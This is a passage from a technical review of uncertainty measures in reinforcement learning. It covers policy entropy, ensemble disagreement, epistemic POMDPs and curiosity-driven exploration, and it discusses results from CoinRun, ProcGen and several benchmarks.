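If the stronger claim is true, entropy cannot detect the coin whatever the threshold. Let *x* be a picture with a coin, *x*′ the same picture without it, and φ the output of the penultimate layer. Then

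$$\phi(x)=\phi(x')\;\Rightarrow\;\pi(\cdot\mid x)=\pi(\cdot\mid x')\;\Rightarrow\;H(\pi(\cdot\mid x))=H(\pi(\cdot\mid x'))$$

The same applies to the other four measures and to any anomaly detector that uses φ. But unchanged entropy doesn't prove that the features are the same.

Suppose the agent approaches a coin on a ledge, assigns 97 percent probability to jumping over it, and spreads the rest evenly over the other 14 actions. Its entropy is about 0.2 nats. As with an agent that can't represent saws, the low entropy accurately reflects how decided the agent is but doesn't reveal the only mistake that matters. Better calibration on the training levels wouldn't help, because jumping was the right action there. A robot's world model that receives no information about motion can fail in the same way.

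Detecting the error requires information that those features don't contain. The image-based helper had the pixels and the test reward. Armstrong and colleagues instead used disagreement between two hypotheses about the reward. Their algorithm, ACE, receives rewards only in the training levels but also collects pictures from 50 levels with moved coins. It forms two reward functions that both fit the training data, one for reaching the right-hand end and one for getting the coin.

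A person looks at an example of what each function rewards and picks the correct function, which gives the agent a single bit of information. After further training on the chosen function, the agent got the coin in 71.70 percent of test levels, compared with 59.13 percent for the standard agent. Without the human choice, an agent that maximised the average of the two functions reached 65.42 percent. ACE is proprietary, so outsiders can't easily check how it produces such a useful pair of hypotheses. Still, asking a person which goal is correct is a sensible use of their time, and a policy that confidently runs right would never prompt that question.

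### YRC-Bench and later tests

CoinRun with a moved coin is an unusually hard case for entropy, so results from other environments matter too. *YRC-Bench* (Danesh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) compared ways of deciding when to hand control to an expert. It used 19 environments: three grid worlds, 11 ProcGen games and five robot-arm tasks. Most of the test versions were larger or harder than the training versions, or contained unfamiliar objects. The benchmark included CoinRun, but with harder levels instead of a misplaced coin.

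The benchmark tests entropy alongside four other confidence scores: the largest logit, the largest probability, the gap between the two largest probabilities, and an "energy" score computed from all the logits. To choose a threshold without using the test environments, Danesh and colleagues train a weaker version of the agent and let it ask the normal agent for help on the training tasks. They keep the threshold that yields the most reward on those tasks. They also train helpers on the test environments, as Trinh and colleagues did, to estimate what is achievable.

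| Finding | Environments, out of 19 |
|---|---|
| Confidence scores significantly beat Deep SVDD | 10 |
| Confidence scores or Deep SVDD came close to the trained helpers | 3 |
| Most first places for any single method | 3 |
| Trained helpers did better when their input included the raw observation | 15 |

Entropy and its relatives therefore did better against Deep SVDD than they had with the moved coin. They worked best where the difficulty showed up in the agent's choice of action. In a grid world where the agent must find a key and unlock a door, a threshold on the largest logit matched the trained helpers. In the climbing game Climber, the confidence scores were statistically indistinguishable from the trained helpers. But asking at random again did surprisingly well, beating more sophisticated methods in several environments. The paper mostly discusses the five scores as a group and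 gives no reason to prefer entropy to the others.

In a task where a robot packs pairs of objects into boxes, the best confidence score reached 0.73, while the weakest trained helper reached 0.83. That helper's only input was the agent's action probabilities, which are also used to calculate entropy. So the probabilities contained more useful information than a threshold on a single score could extract, although the helper also had the advantage of training on the test task. In the other four robot tasks, the gap was at least 20.9 percent.

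The choice of the 19 environments may also make the method for choosing thresholds look better than it is. Danesh and colleagues left out environments where they couldn't build a weaker agent that did about as badly on the training tasks as the normal agent did on the test tasks. A designer facing an unforeseen change wouldn't know whether the weaker agent was a realistic stand-in.

More recent work tries either to prevent agents from learning the wrong goal or to train them directly to ask for help. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) changes the training objective so that the agent minimises its largest shortfall from the best achievable reward on any level. This gives weight to rare levels where the intended goal and its substitute require different behaviour.

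*HiL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI coding agents know when to ask a person for missing information. In April 2026, leading models solved 75 to 89 percent of tasks when they had all the information, but 4 to 24 percent when they had to notice that something was unclear. Reinforcement learning could close that gap. The benchmark doesn't test entropy, but the result suggests that agents can learn when to ask if their training rewards asking, which the CoinRun agent's training never did.

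## Unfamiliar mazes: when acting at random is the right choice

The CoinRun agent that jumps over the coin has low entropy just before its mistake. In other tasks, the best policy can have the highest possible entropy. A perfect rock-paper-scissors player chooses each move with probability 1/3, which gives an entropy of ln 3, or 1.10 nats, the maximum for three actions. This player may know all the rules and payoffs, and more experience wouldn't lower its entropy.

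*If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?* (Eysenbach and Levine, 2019) points out that an opponent can exploit a predictable player. In rock-paper-scissors, someone who plays rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each loses an average of 0.25 points per round to an opponent who always plays paper. Playing each move equally often loses nothing on average, whatever the opponent does.

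### An unfamiliar level as hidden information

Acting at random can also be the best choice for an agent that lacks knowledge. *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a robot zookeeper that has to find the otters in a zoo it has never visited. It can look through the windows of the enclosures, which works 95 percent of the time in any zoo, or read a hand-drawn map that shows exactly where the otters are. During training the map is the better option, because the robot can learn to read every training map perfectly. In new zoos it will misread some maps, and if it misreads more than 5 percent of them, looking through the windows is better. The otters' location is partly hidden from a robot that can't read the map reliably, even though the map shows it.

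Researchers usually model a task as a Markov decision process, which specifies the states, the actions, the rewards and how each action changes the state. In a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, the agent sees only part of the state. Ghosh and colleagues define an *epistemic POMDP* to describe an agent on unfamiliar levels. It contains every decision process *M* that is consistent with the training data *D*, weighted by its probability given those data. Each episode draws one of them at random, and the agent has to act in it without knowing which one it is. If the initial probabilities are right, a policy's average return in the epistemic POMDP equals its expected return at test time:

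$$J_{\text{epistemic}}(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{M\sim P(M\mid D)}\big[J_M(\pi)\big]$$

The best policy for unfamiliar levels is therefore the best policy for a problem with hidden information. Such a policy generally needs memory, because earlier events in the episode are evidence about which process the agent is in. A policy without memory may have to act at random instead.

### The guessing game

Ghosh and colleagues showed this with a game in which an agent guesses the label of a picture of clothing. The agent loses a point for each wrong guess and has to keep guessing about the same picture until it is right or reaches the limit of 20 guesses. They trained an agent with DQN on 10,000 pictures, and it learned to give each picture a single label. On a new picture, it was either right immediately or repeated the same wrong guess until it reached the limit. Two variants did as well as this agent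 in training and better on new pictures. One guessed at random after its first error, and the other worked through the labels from most to least likely.

Suppose there are only two labels, and the agent believes with probability 0.9 that the picture shows a shirt and with probability 0.1 that it shows a coat. An agent without memory guesses "shirt" with the same probability *q* every time. It needs 1/*q* guesses on average if the picture is a shirt and 1/(1 − *q*) if it is a coat, so the expected number of guesses is

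$$N(q)=\frac{0.9}{q}+\frac{0.1}{1-q}$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$\frac{0.9}{q^2}=\frac{0.1}{(1-q)^2}\quad\Rightarrow\quad\frac{q}{1-q}=\sqrt{\frac{0.9}{0.1}}=3$$

The agent should guess "shirt" 75 percent of the time and "coat" 25 percent. These odds are the square root of its belief odds, a rule that Eysenbach and Levine had derived for an agent that retries a task until it succeeds.

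| Strategy | Expected wrong guesses | Policy entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Always "shirt" | 2, with a limit of 20 guesses | 0 |
| "Shirt" 90%, "coat" 10% | 1 | 0.33 |
| "Shirt" 75%, "coat" 25% | 0.6 | 0.56 |
| "Shirt" 50%, "coat" 50% | 1 | 0.69 |
| With memory: "shirt", then "coat" | 0.1 | 0 |

The belief has an entropy of 0.33 nats. The best policy without memory has an entropy of 0.56, and the best policy with memory has an entropy of zero, although both agents are equally unsure about the picture. The difference between belief entropy and policy entropy can be much larger with more labels. If an agent gives one label a probability of 0.91 and nine others 0.01 each, its belief has an entropy of 0.50 nats, but its best memoryless policy has an entropy of 1.76, out of a maximum of 2.30. Someone who used policy entropy to judge confidence would conclude that the agent had little idea of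 the answer, when it is 91 percent sure.

The number of attempts matters as well. If the game ended after one guess, the best policy would always be "shirt", with zero entropy.

An agent with nothing to learn can also have the same policy as the unsure one. Eysenbach and Levine show that maximum-entropy training produces the square-root rule when the rewards are half the logarithms of the beliefs. With a temperature of 1, an agent that is certain one action is worth 1.10 more than the other chooses the better action 75 percent of the time. The two agents' action probabilities are identical, so no measure calculated from them can show which agent is unsure.

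### Ignorance with zero entropy

Ghosh and colleagues write that the best policy's randomness reflects the agent's epistemic uncertainty, and that a general-purpose entropy bonus can fail badly because it ignores that uncertainty. In one of their proofs, the agent moves down a branching tree by choosing left or right at each step. The reward is equally likely to be at the far left or the far right of the bottom row, and if the agent reaches the bottom without finding it, it returns to the top.

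The best memoryless policy picks a direction at the top, with each equally likely, and then keeps going in that direction. In a tree with ten successive choices, it finds the reward on half of its attempts. An agent that also switched direction 10 percent of the time at each of the nine lower choices would succeed on only 19 percent, and one that chose at random with equal odds everywhere would succeed on 0.1 percent.

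So randomness is useful only at the top. At the nine lower choices the best policy has zero entropy, even though the agent still doesn't know which side the reward is on. Even for an ideal agent, entropy shows where randomising is useful rather than where the agent is ignorant.

In another of their examples, the agent can do nothing and earn nothing, or flip one of two switches. One switch earns 1 point and the other loses 2, and the agent has no idea which is which. Flipping either one loses half a point on average, so the best memoryless policy is to do nothing, with zero entropy. But two policies, each trained under a different one of the two possibilities, would choose different switches. Their disagreement would reveal the uncertainty that the best policy's entropy doesn't, although neither would choose the right action, doing nothing.

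### Exploring when the ensemble splits

Ghosh and colleagues used disagreement among policies in an algorithm called LEEP. It trains four PPO policies on overlapping random samples of the training levels and penalises each policy for differing from a combined one. The combined policy takes the highest probability that any member gives each action, then rescales these probabilities to add up to 1. Suppose the only actions are left and right, and three members go left with probability 0.9 while the fourth goes right with probability 0.9. A plain average of the four would go left 70 percent of the time, but LEEP's combined policy goes left 50 percent of the time. Its entropy is 0.69 nats, compared with 0.33 for each member.

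LEEP, trained on 200 levels of each game, beat PPO on new levels in three ProcGen games (Maze, Heist and Dodgeball) and matched it in a fourth, BigFish. Mixing separately trained policies without the penalty also beat PPO in Maze, but by less than LEEP did, and a version of LEEP that used the plain average did worse than the standard version.

Zisselman, Lavie and colleagues (2023), in *Explore to Generalize in Zero-Shot RL*, suspected that random actions were a poor way to explore. Their algorithm, ExpGen, replaces them with a policy trained to explore:

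1. Train ten PPO policies without memory to earn reward on the training levels.
2. Train another policy, with memory, to visit as many different states as possible. Its reward at each step is the logarithm of the distance between the current picture and the second-closest earlier picture from the same episode.
3. On a new level, draw an action from each of the ten policies, and follow the ensemble if at least *k* of them match.
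4. Otherwise, let the exploration policy act for a random number of steps before following the ensemble again.

The random number of steps keeps the agent from moving back and forth forever between a place where the ensemble agrees and one where it doesn't.

The exploration policy maximises the entropy of the states it visits, which differs from policy entropy. Because it has memory, it can choose every action with certainty and still cover a whole maze. An agent could therefore explore as thoroughly as possible with a policy entropy of zero.

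In Maze, a mouse has to reach a piece of cheese. In Heist, Keshari's agents had done no better than random play on new levels. Finishing a level in either game earns 10 points, so dividing the average score by 10 gives the success rate. The table shows the results on new levels after training on 200 levels.

| Method | Maze | Heist |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 56% | 24% |
| IDAAC, the strongest earlier method across ProcGen | 56% | 35% |
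| LEEP | 66% | 45% |
| ExpGen | 83% | 74% |

ExpGen had an advantage in only a few games. It also came first in Jumper, a game about finding a carrot. But it scored 6.0 in BigFish, compared with 18.5 for IDAAC, and it scored lower than plain PPO in Plunder. Training the ensemble with IDAAC instead of PPO removed most of these weaknesses.

### Does disagreement detect ignorance?

ExpGen's success could mean that the policies disagree in states where they haven't learned what to do. It could also mean that exploration is so useful in a maze that almost any reasonable way of triggering it would work.

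Some of the evidence supports the first explanation. The exploration policy learns to avoid the goal, because finishing the level would end its reward. So ExpGen can finish so many levels only if the ensemble often takes over at the right time, which means that agreement within the ensemble probably indicates, to some extent, when its policies can reach the goal.

But most of the gain over PPO comes from what the agent does when the ensemble disagrees. When Zisselman and colleagues replaced exploration with a random action, the success rate in Maze fell from 82 to 62 percent, six points above PPO. The exploration policy was effective because it generalized well to new mazes. Its own reward was only 1.7 percent lower there than on the training mazes, while a policy trained to reach the cheese scored 38.8 percent lower.

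Memory alone did not produce useful exploration. Adding it to PPO left the success rate in Maze at 54 percent. In another test, the researchers hid the walls and the cheese, so an agent could find its way only by moving and remembering the result. After training on 128 such mazes, the agent solved 85 percent of them but did no better than an untrained policy on new ones, because it had memorised the routes.

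A follow-up paper, *Blindfolded Experts Generalize Better* (Zisselman, Mutti and colleagues, 2025), reports similar benefits without measuring disagreement. People played 200 levels each of Maze and Heist while seeing either the whole level or only their immediate surroundings. Those with the restricted view had to explore, and took an average of 52 steps to solve a maze, compared with 29 for those who saw the whole level. The researchers then trained networks with memory to imitate the players, and showed every network the whole level. Those that imitated the restricted players did better on new levels. Giving the other networks more than twice as many demonstrations, to match the total number of steps, did not close the gap in Maze.

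Researchers could test whether disagreement is a useful trigger for exploration in ExpGen by having the exploration policy take over at random moments, as often as disagreement would trigger it. Zisselman and colleagues don't report this control. It matters because asking for help at random beat all five uncertainty rules in Trinh and colleagues' CoinRun study.

ExpGen's vote count also mixes disagreement between policies with randomness within each one. Suppose two routes to a key in Heist are equally short, and all ten policies choose evenly between them. The policies are identical and have nothing left to learn about this choice. But ExpGen requires eight matching votes in Heist, and these policies would reach that threshold only 11 percent of the time. The agent would usually start exploring even though either route was fine.

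Zisselman and colleagues also chose *k* separately for each game. They used 6 in Maze and 8 in Heist, but 1 in CoinRun and four other games, where a single vote counts as agreement and the ensemble can never trigger exploration. Agents in those games surely face unfamiliar situations too, but exploration may be less useful there, or more dangerous, as in the example with the two switches. The best threshold therefore depends on what exploring would achieve as well as on how uncertain the policies are. Zisselman and colleagues acknowledge the danger and suggest adding an ensemble that estimates how good each action is, so that the agent can rule out unsafe ones.

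Mazes would allow a direct test of whether disagreement measures ignorance, because a program can calculate the shortest route from any position. Researchers could check how often the ensemble's most popular move lies on that route when the policies agree and when they don't. If it does so much less often when they disagree, then disagreement predicts mistakes. Until someone reports such a test, ExpGen is good evidence that disagreement is useful for deciding when to explore a maze, but only weak evidence that it measures ignorance.

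### What averaging can erase

Combining policies can also change how they use information. Galozy (2026), in *On the Structural Non-Preservation of Epistemic Behaviour under Policy Transformation*, studied agents that see a clue, remember it and later act on it. The measure *d* compares an agent's action probabilities at the same later observation after two different clues:

$$d(\pi)=\sum_a\big|\pi(a\mid\text{clue }0)-\pi(a\mid\text{clue }1)\big|$$

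It is 0 if the clue makes no difference and 2 if the agent never takes the same action after both clues.

Suppose one policy goes left after a red light and right after a green one, and another does the opposite. Each has zero entropy and a *d* of 2. Their average goes left half the time whatever the light was, so its entropy is 0.69 nats and its *d* is 0. Someone who measured only the averaged policy might conclude that it had never received the clue, although both members retain the clue and act on it.

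This is an extreme case, since two policies that always act in opposite ways can't both be right. Galozy shows more generally that an averaged policy's *d* can't exceed the average of its members' *d* values. In a small grid world, a policy that used the clue had a *d* of 2, one that ignored it had 0, and a majority vote had 1. The policy that ignored the clue earned a high return when the goal was in its usual place 90 percent of the time, so its return didn't reveal the problem until the odds were reversed and it did badly.

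ExpGen largely avoids this because its ten reward-seeking policies have no memory and vote instead of being averaged. But averaging an exploration policy that follows the left-hand wall of a maze with one that follows the right-hand wall might produce a policy that follows neither.

Averaging can also help. In *How Ensembles of Distilled Policies Improve Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Weltevrede, Spaan and colleagues trained networks to imitate a single teacher that moved a simulated robot arm, then averaged the networks' outputs. On arm positions that weren't in the training data, the average return rose from 0.78 with one network to 0.86 with ten and 0.98 with a hundred. The networks were all learning the same behaviour, so many of their differences probably came from randomness in training, which averaging reduces. In Galozy's example, the policies differ because they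 use the clue differently.

### An alarm that rarely went off

Disagreement among policies can also stay low when an agent is clearly failing. Petrazzini and Antonelo (2026), in *Disagreement-Regularized Imitation Learning for Image-Based Continuous Control with Gaussian and Beta Policies*, studied this in CarRacing, a driving game with a new track in each episode. They trained five policies to imitate an expert driver, then trained a separate learner with a reward of +1 when the policies' disagreement was below a threshold and −1 when it was above. They set the threshold at the 98th percentile of disagreement on the expert's data, so that the learner would stay in situations like those the expert had demonstrated.

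One type of learner drew its commands from a normal distribution, and the game clipped any outside the permitted range. The other used a beta distribution, which produces only permitted commands. Both used the same kind of ensemble. With the beta learner, disagreement often stayed below the threshold even when the car was scoring badly or had left the track, so the reward was almost always +1.

Part of the reason may lie in the formula for disagreement, which includes the learner's own command:

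$$u(s,a)=a^{\top}\Sigma(s)\,a$$

Here *a* contains the learner's steering and its combined throttle and brake command, and Σ describes how much the five policies' commands vary in state *s*. If the learner only steers, reducing the steering command from 1 to 0.3 divides the score by 11, even though the five policies disagree as much as before. A learner that gives gentler commands can therefore stay below the threshold without being in a more familiar situation.

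With 20 demonstrations from an expert that also used a beta distribution, the beta learner's average score fell from 794 before this training to 267 at the end. Petrazzini and Antonelo attribute the decline to the nearly constant reward. But the other learner, whose disagreement score did sometimes cross the threshold, reached 720 on the same demonstrations and then fell to 240, so the lack of threshold crossings can't fully explain the decline. Each setting had only one main training run.

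## Ensembles of value estimates: separating ignorance from chance

Policies can disagree even when there is nothing left to learn, as when two routes to a key are equally short. Value estimates are less prone to this problem because the reward an agent can expect after an action, if it acts optimally from then on, has one correct value. If two estimates of it differ, at least one is wrong. This is the strongest argument for treating disagreement as a measure of what an agent doesn't know. This measure requires ensemble members that agree only where data have made them agree, and a way to tell ignorance from chance.

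### Training members that can disagree

Osband, Blundell and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Exploration via Bootstrapped DQN*, built an ensemble of this kind by extending DQN, which trains a network to estimate the action-value *Q*(*s*, *a*). When the agent takes action *a* in state *s*, receives reward *r* and arrives in state *s*′, DQN moves its estimate towards the target

$$y=r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q^-(s',a')$$

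where γ is the discount factor and *Q*⁻ is an older copy of the network. Bootstrapped DQN trains *K* such estimates:

1. Build a network whose early layers feed *K* separate output branches, called heads, and give each head random starting weights.
2. At the start of each episode, pick one head at random and take the actions it values most until the episode ends.
3. Store every step in memory, with *K* coin flips that decide which heads will learn from it.
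4. Train each head on the steps assigned to it, using a target from its own older copy.

The coin flips imitate the bootstrap, a statistical method that estimates how uncertain a result is by recomputing it on random samples of the data.

The separate targets matter because value estimates are trained on other value estimates. Suppose state A always leads to state B with no reward, and two heads value B at 0 and 10. Without discounting, heads trained on their own targets will also value A at 0 and 10. If both were trained on the average, they would value A at 5, and their disagreement would disappear there even though A leads to a part of the game where the agent's value estimates are still uncertain.

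In 49 Atari games, an agent with ten heads reached human performance on average 30 percent faster than DQN. But the researchers left out the coin flips, because training every head on all the data worked about as well and took less computation. The heads also shared their early layers, which the researchers acknowledge reduces their diversity. The heads differed only because they had different starting weights and separate targets.

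The researchers also let the heads vote on each action. In their videos, the heads agreed at clearly crucial decisions and varied at less important ones, and they concluded that the algorithm "can know what it doesn't know". The pattern looks more like a sign of how much a decision matters than of what the algorithm knows. If ten heads value each of two moves at 5, give or take 0.01, their votes may split evenly even though their value estimates barely differ. The spread of the value estimates is therefore a better measure of ignorance than the split in the votes.

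### Fixed random priors

Random starting weights don't guarantee that members will disagree in unfamiliar states. If an agent has never received a reward, every member may learn to output zero everywhere, including in states the agent has never visited. Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018), in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, addressed this by adding a fixed random network *p* to each member's trainable network *f*:

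$$Q_k(s,a)=f_k(s,a)+p_k(s,a)$$

Training changes only the trainable network *f*. Suppose the correct value in a familiar state is zero, and two members' fixed networks output 0.3 and −0.2 there. Their trainable networks learn to output −0.3 and 0.2, so both sums are zero. In an unfamiliar state, the fixed networks might output 0.9 and −0.7. If the trainable networks still output −0.3 and 0.2, the members' estimates are 0.6 and −0.5.

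For linear models with normally distributed noise, Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer proved that this method can produce exact samples from the Bayesian posterior if each ensemble member also trains on suitably randomised data. The spread of the members' estimates then reflects the uncertainty that remains after seeing the data, but this guarantee does not extend to deep networks.

One test of the idea used a grid with *N* rows, where the agent drops one row at each step and can move left or right. Moving right carries a small penalty, and the agent gets the reward of 1 only if it moves right every time. Exploring with random actions takes on the order of 2^*N* episodes, or about 10¹⁸ for the largest grid, with *N* = 60. Of the three ensembles tested, each with 20 members, only the one with fixed random networks scaled to large grids. In a harder version of Cartpole, where the pole starts out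 hanging down, it was the only method tested that ever earned a positive reward. These experiments show that the added disagreement helped exploration, but they don't compare its size with the members' actual errors.

### Splitting the variance

A member can also estimate how much the outcome varies by chance. Let member *k* predict a return with mean μ_k and variance σ_k². To get a prediction *Z* from the whole ensemble, choose a member at random and draw a return from its distribution. For member *k*, the average of *Z*² is σ_k² + μ_k². Averaging over the members and subtracting the square of the overall mean μ gives

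$$\operatorname{Var}(Z)=\frac1K\sum_k(\sigma_k^2+\mu_k^2)-\mu^2=\underbrace{\frac1K\sum_k\sigma_k^2}_{\text{chance}}+\underbrace{\frac1K\sum_k(\mu_k-\mu)^2}_{\text{ignorance}}$$

The first part is the average member variance, and the second is the variance of the member means.

| Predictions of two members | Average member variance | Variance of member means | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both predict a fair gamble between 0 and 10 | 25 | 0 | 25 |
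| One firmly predicts 0, the other 10 | 0 | 25 | 25 |
| One predicts the fair gamble, the other firmly predicts 5 | 12.5 | 0 | 12.5 |

The first two ensembles give the same overall prediction, an even chance of 0 or 10, so that prediction alone isn't enough to tell them apart. In the first, the members all predict that the outcome depends on chance, while in the second, each member predicts a single outcome with certainty. At least one member of the second ensemble must therefore be wrong, and more data could show this.

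Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer illustrate the difference between ignorance and chance with coin tosses. If every probability of heads is equally likely at first, the variance of the belief about that probability is 0.011 after ten heads and ten tails, and 0.0001 after a thousand of each. The variance of a single toss, counting heads as 1 and tails as 0, stays at about 0.25.

In the third row of the table, the members disagree about whether chance affects the return, but the split assigns nothing to ignorance because it compares only their means. *On the Importance of Exploration for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Kolter and Raileanu, 2023) uses a different split that captures this disagreement. Each member predicts several quantiles of the return, and the ignorance part is the variance between members at each quantile, averaged over the quantiles. With two quantiles, the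 members in the third row predict (0, 10) and (5, 5), so this split assigns 6.25 to ignorance and 6.25 to chance. The two splits give the same results for the first two rows.

Their algorithm uses the uncertainty that comes from ignorance to choose what to explore in ProcGen, where it was the first method based on action-values to reach state-of-the-art scores. They count the agent's uncertainty about which level it is in as chance, because the same state can have different values in different levels. But an agent with memory could reduce this uncertainty by looking around, like Ghosh and colleagues' robot zookeeper.

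Separating ignorance from chance matters most when some states are noisier than others. Total uncertainty, which combines the two, can then be high in a noisy region where the model has little left to learn. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows that if noise is the same everywhere, total uncertainty still identifies roughly the right places to explore.

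### The noisy television

A common way to encourage exploration is to reward the agent for its own prediction errors, but the agent may then get stuck in front of anything unpredictable. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) traces this problem to 1991 work by Jürgen Schmidhuber. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018) demonstrated it by putting a television in a maze and letting the agent change the channel at random. Learning slowed drastically, though agents that trained for long enough sometimes learned to reach the goal consistently.

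If an outcome *x* has mean *m* and variance σ², the expected squared error of a prediction *f* is

$$\mathbb{E}[(x-f)^2]=(f-m)^2+\sigma^2$$

Training can remove only the first term. For a pixel that is equally likely to be black (0) or white (1), the best prediction is 0.5, and its squared error is always 0.25. An ensemble's members should all come to predict 0.5, so their disagreement falls to zero.

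*Curiosity-Critic* (2026) shows how much the error term can harm learning. Half of a 30-by-30 grid displayed a new random pattern of 200 pixels on every visit, and the other half was predictable. After 35,000 steps, an agent rewarded for prediction error still had an average error of 7.11 on the predictable half. This is close to the 7.07 that a perfect model would have on the random half, which suggests that the agent had learned almost nothing about the predictable half. With another curiosity reward, the error was 2.94.

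Pathak, Gandhi and Gupta (2019), in *Self-Supervised Exploration via Disagreement*, rewarded agents for disagreement among models. They trained five models to predict what would happen next, each with different starting weights and its own random sample of the data, and used the variance of the predictions as the reward. In one test, a handwritten 0 always led to another 0, while a 1 led to a random digit from 2 to 9. The reward for prediction error stayed higher for the 1s, but disagreement fell almost to zero for both. In a maze, the two rewards worked about equally well until a television was added, when disagreement worked better.

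Disagreement takes time to fade, however. If each member has averaged *n* independent outcomes, the variance of the members' means is about σ²/*n*. A state with noise variance 25 therefore produces as much disagreement after 100 visits as a state with noise variance 1 does after four (0.25). Hou, An and Du (2025) argue in *Beyond Noisy-TVs* that agents rewarded for uncertainty eventually stop watching the television, but waste many samples first.

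Disagreement can also fade while there is still something to learn. Pathak and colleagues give the example of a robot playing with a bunch of keys, whose movements follow physical laws but are extremely hard to predict. If all five models end up making the same imprecise, averaged prediction, the robot will move on to something else, which is often sensible. But their agreement shows only that these models have stopped improving. A better model might still learn how the keys move.

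### Four requirements

Charpentier and colleagues tested whether uncertainty estimates behave as this theory predicts. They combined DQN with four methods, including an ensemble, and trained each combination with five random seeds in Cartpole, Acrobot and LunarLander. To create an unfamiliar environment, they replaced the agent's observations with pure noise. They also made milder changes to the observations, the actions and the physics.

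| Requirement | Ensemble |
|---|---|
| Epistemic uncertainty falls as the agent trains in one environment | Not met |
| In training, following a randomly chosen member works better than following random draws from the predicted chance | Met |
| Epistemic uncertainty is higher in a very different environment | Not met |
| Following a randomly chosen member also works better in changed environments | Met |

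The ensemble met the two requirements for choosing actions but failed the two for interpreting its disagreement. The disagreement rose or failed to settle during training, and it distinguished pure noise from normal play poorly. The two successes are also less impressive than they look, because an agent that acts on random draws from its predicted distribution of outcomes keeps gambling no matter how much it learns.

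The scale of the values may explain some of the failure. A Cartpole agent earns more as it learns to keep the pole up for longer, so its value estimates grow. If they grow tenfold while the members' relative differences stay the same, the variance grows a hundredfold. Charpentier and colleagues rescaled each curve to run from 0 to 1, which doesn't correct for this. A simple check would be to divide the members' standard deviation by their average value.

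Their ensemble also had no fixed random networks, and pure noise is only one kind of unfamiliar input. Ensembles did better in Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro's benchmark, which altered Cartpole's physics instead. Even so, the results are strong evidence against assuming that disagreement in a DQN ensemble measures knowledge. Of the four methods, only an evidential network, which estimates how much training data lies near an input, met all the requirements.

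### Disagreement within a single agent

Filos and colleagues found a way to measure disagreement without training an ensemble. An agent with one world model and one value function can estimate a state's value directly. It can also use the model to predict one step ahead, then add the predicted reward to the value of the predicted state. Predicting *k* steps ahead gives

$$\hat v^{k}(s)=\sum_{i=1}^{k}\gamma^{i-1}\hat r_i+\gamma^k\hat v(\hat s_k)$$

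With a correct model and value function, the estimate would be the same for every *k*. Filos and colleagues call the standard deviation across these estimates model-value inconsistency. If the direct estimate is 5 and the estimates from one and two steps ahead are 8 and 3, the inconsistency is 2.05.

In five ProcGen games, with agents trained on different numbers of levels, inconsistency was always low on the training levels and higher on new ones. As the number of training levels increased, inconsistency on new levels fell and the agents' scores there improved. This is better evidence than a novelty test, because the signal fell as the agents became more competent, even though the test levels were still new to them. But these results are averages over whole games, with three seeds, so they don't show whether the signal is high in the particular states where the agent is wrong.

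The signal also helped with exploration. In a walking task where the maximum score was 1,000 and small rewards counted as zero, a standard agent scored 570. Planning with the average of the estimates raised this to 690, and adding a bonus for inconsistency raised it to 1,000. A real ensemble of value functions, used in the same way, scored 980. When rewards were even rarer, the standard agent scored 80, planning with the average scored 210, adding the bonus scored 330, and the real ensemble scored 280.

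Consistency doesn't guarantee accuracy. A model that predicts no reward anywhere is consistent with a value function that outputs zero everywhere. The walking agent learned its value function entirely from its model's predictions, so any error in the predicted rewards passes into the values and may not make the two inconsistent. Filos and colleagues note that training on real data prevents such empty solutions, but it does so only for the situations the data cover.

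### When the spread misleads

The members of a real ensemble can share errors too. Suppose each member's error has a mean of zero and a variance of *v*, and any two members' errors have a correlation of ρ. Then for *K* members,

$$\text{expected disagreement}=v(1-\rho)\Big(1-\frac1K\Big),\qquad \text{expected squared error of the average}=v\Big(\rho+\frac{1-\rho}{K}\Big)$$

With ten members and *v* = 1, raising the correlation between their errors from 0 to 0.9 reduces the expected disagreement from 0.90 to 0.09 but increases the expected squared error of the ensemble's average from 0.10 to 0.91. Someone who saw only the disagreement would think the ensemble had improved greatly. Sharing data, layers, architecture or training targets can correlate the members' errors, and members in the Atari version of Bootstrapped DQN shared the first three.

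Members can also disagree when no ignorance remains for more data to remove. Suppose an action's reward has a variance of 25, and each member moves its estimate a tenth of the way towards every new reward it receives. The variance of each estimate settles at 25 × 0.1/1.9, or about 1.3. Members that learn from separate draws will keep disagreeing by about that much however long they train, because each estimate still depends heavily on the last few rewards. Smaller updates would reduce the disagreement.

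Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that uncertainty estimates in reinforcement learning usually contain errors, partly because each value estimate learns from other estimates and because the data change as the agent's behaviour changes. They add that even a biased estimate helps with exploration. That is a reasonable defence of their algorithm, but it means that successful exploration is weak evidence that disagreement measures ignorance accurately.

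### Choosing which experiences to replay

DQN keeps its past experiences in a memory and learns from them repeatedly. A common improvement is to replay most often the ones with the largest prediction errors, but this has the same flaw as the noisy television, since a random reward keeps causing errors after the agent has learned its average. Carrasco-Davis, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Prioritized Experience Replay*, instead gave each experience the priority

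$$p=\tfrac12\ln\!\Big(1+\frac{E}{A}\Big)$$

where *A* is the estimated chance and *E* the estimated ignorance, both from an ensemble that predicts quantiles. This is the information gain from one more observation in a simple Bayesian model. The noisy state after 100 visits and the quiet state after four visits both had a disagreement of 0.25. Using that as *E*, the formula gives 0.005 for the noisy state and 0.11 for the quiet one, since another look at the quiet state would be about 22 times as informative.

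Besides disagreement, their *E* includes the squared distance between the ensemble's average prediction and its training target. Without this term, *E* would indicate no ignorance when the members start out identical or collapse to the same output. A noisy target is usually some distance from even a correct prediction, so the term also includes some chance, but dividing by *A* largely cancels it.

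The first test of the method used five options with the same average reward of 2 and increasing amounts of noise. Replaying by prediction error favoured the noisiest options. The new priority did about as well as replaying by each estimate's true distance from the correct mean, which is available only because the task was designed with a known mean. This is one of the few tests here that compare an uncertainty signal with the actual error.

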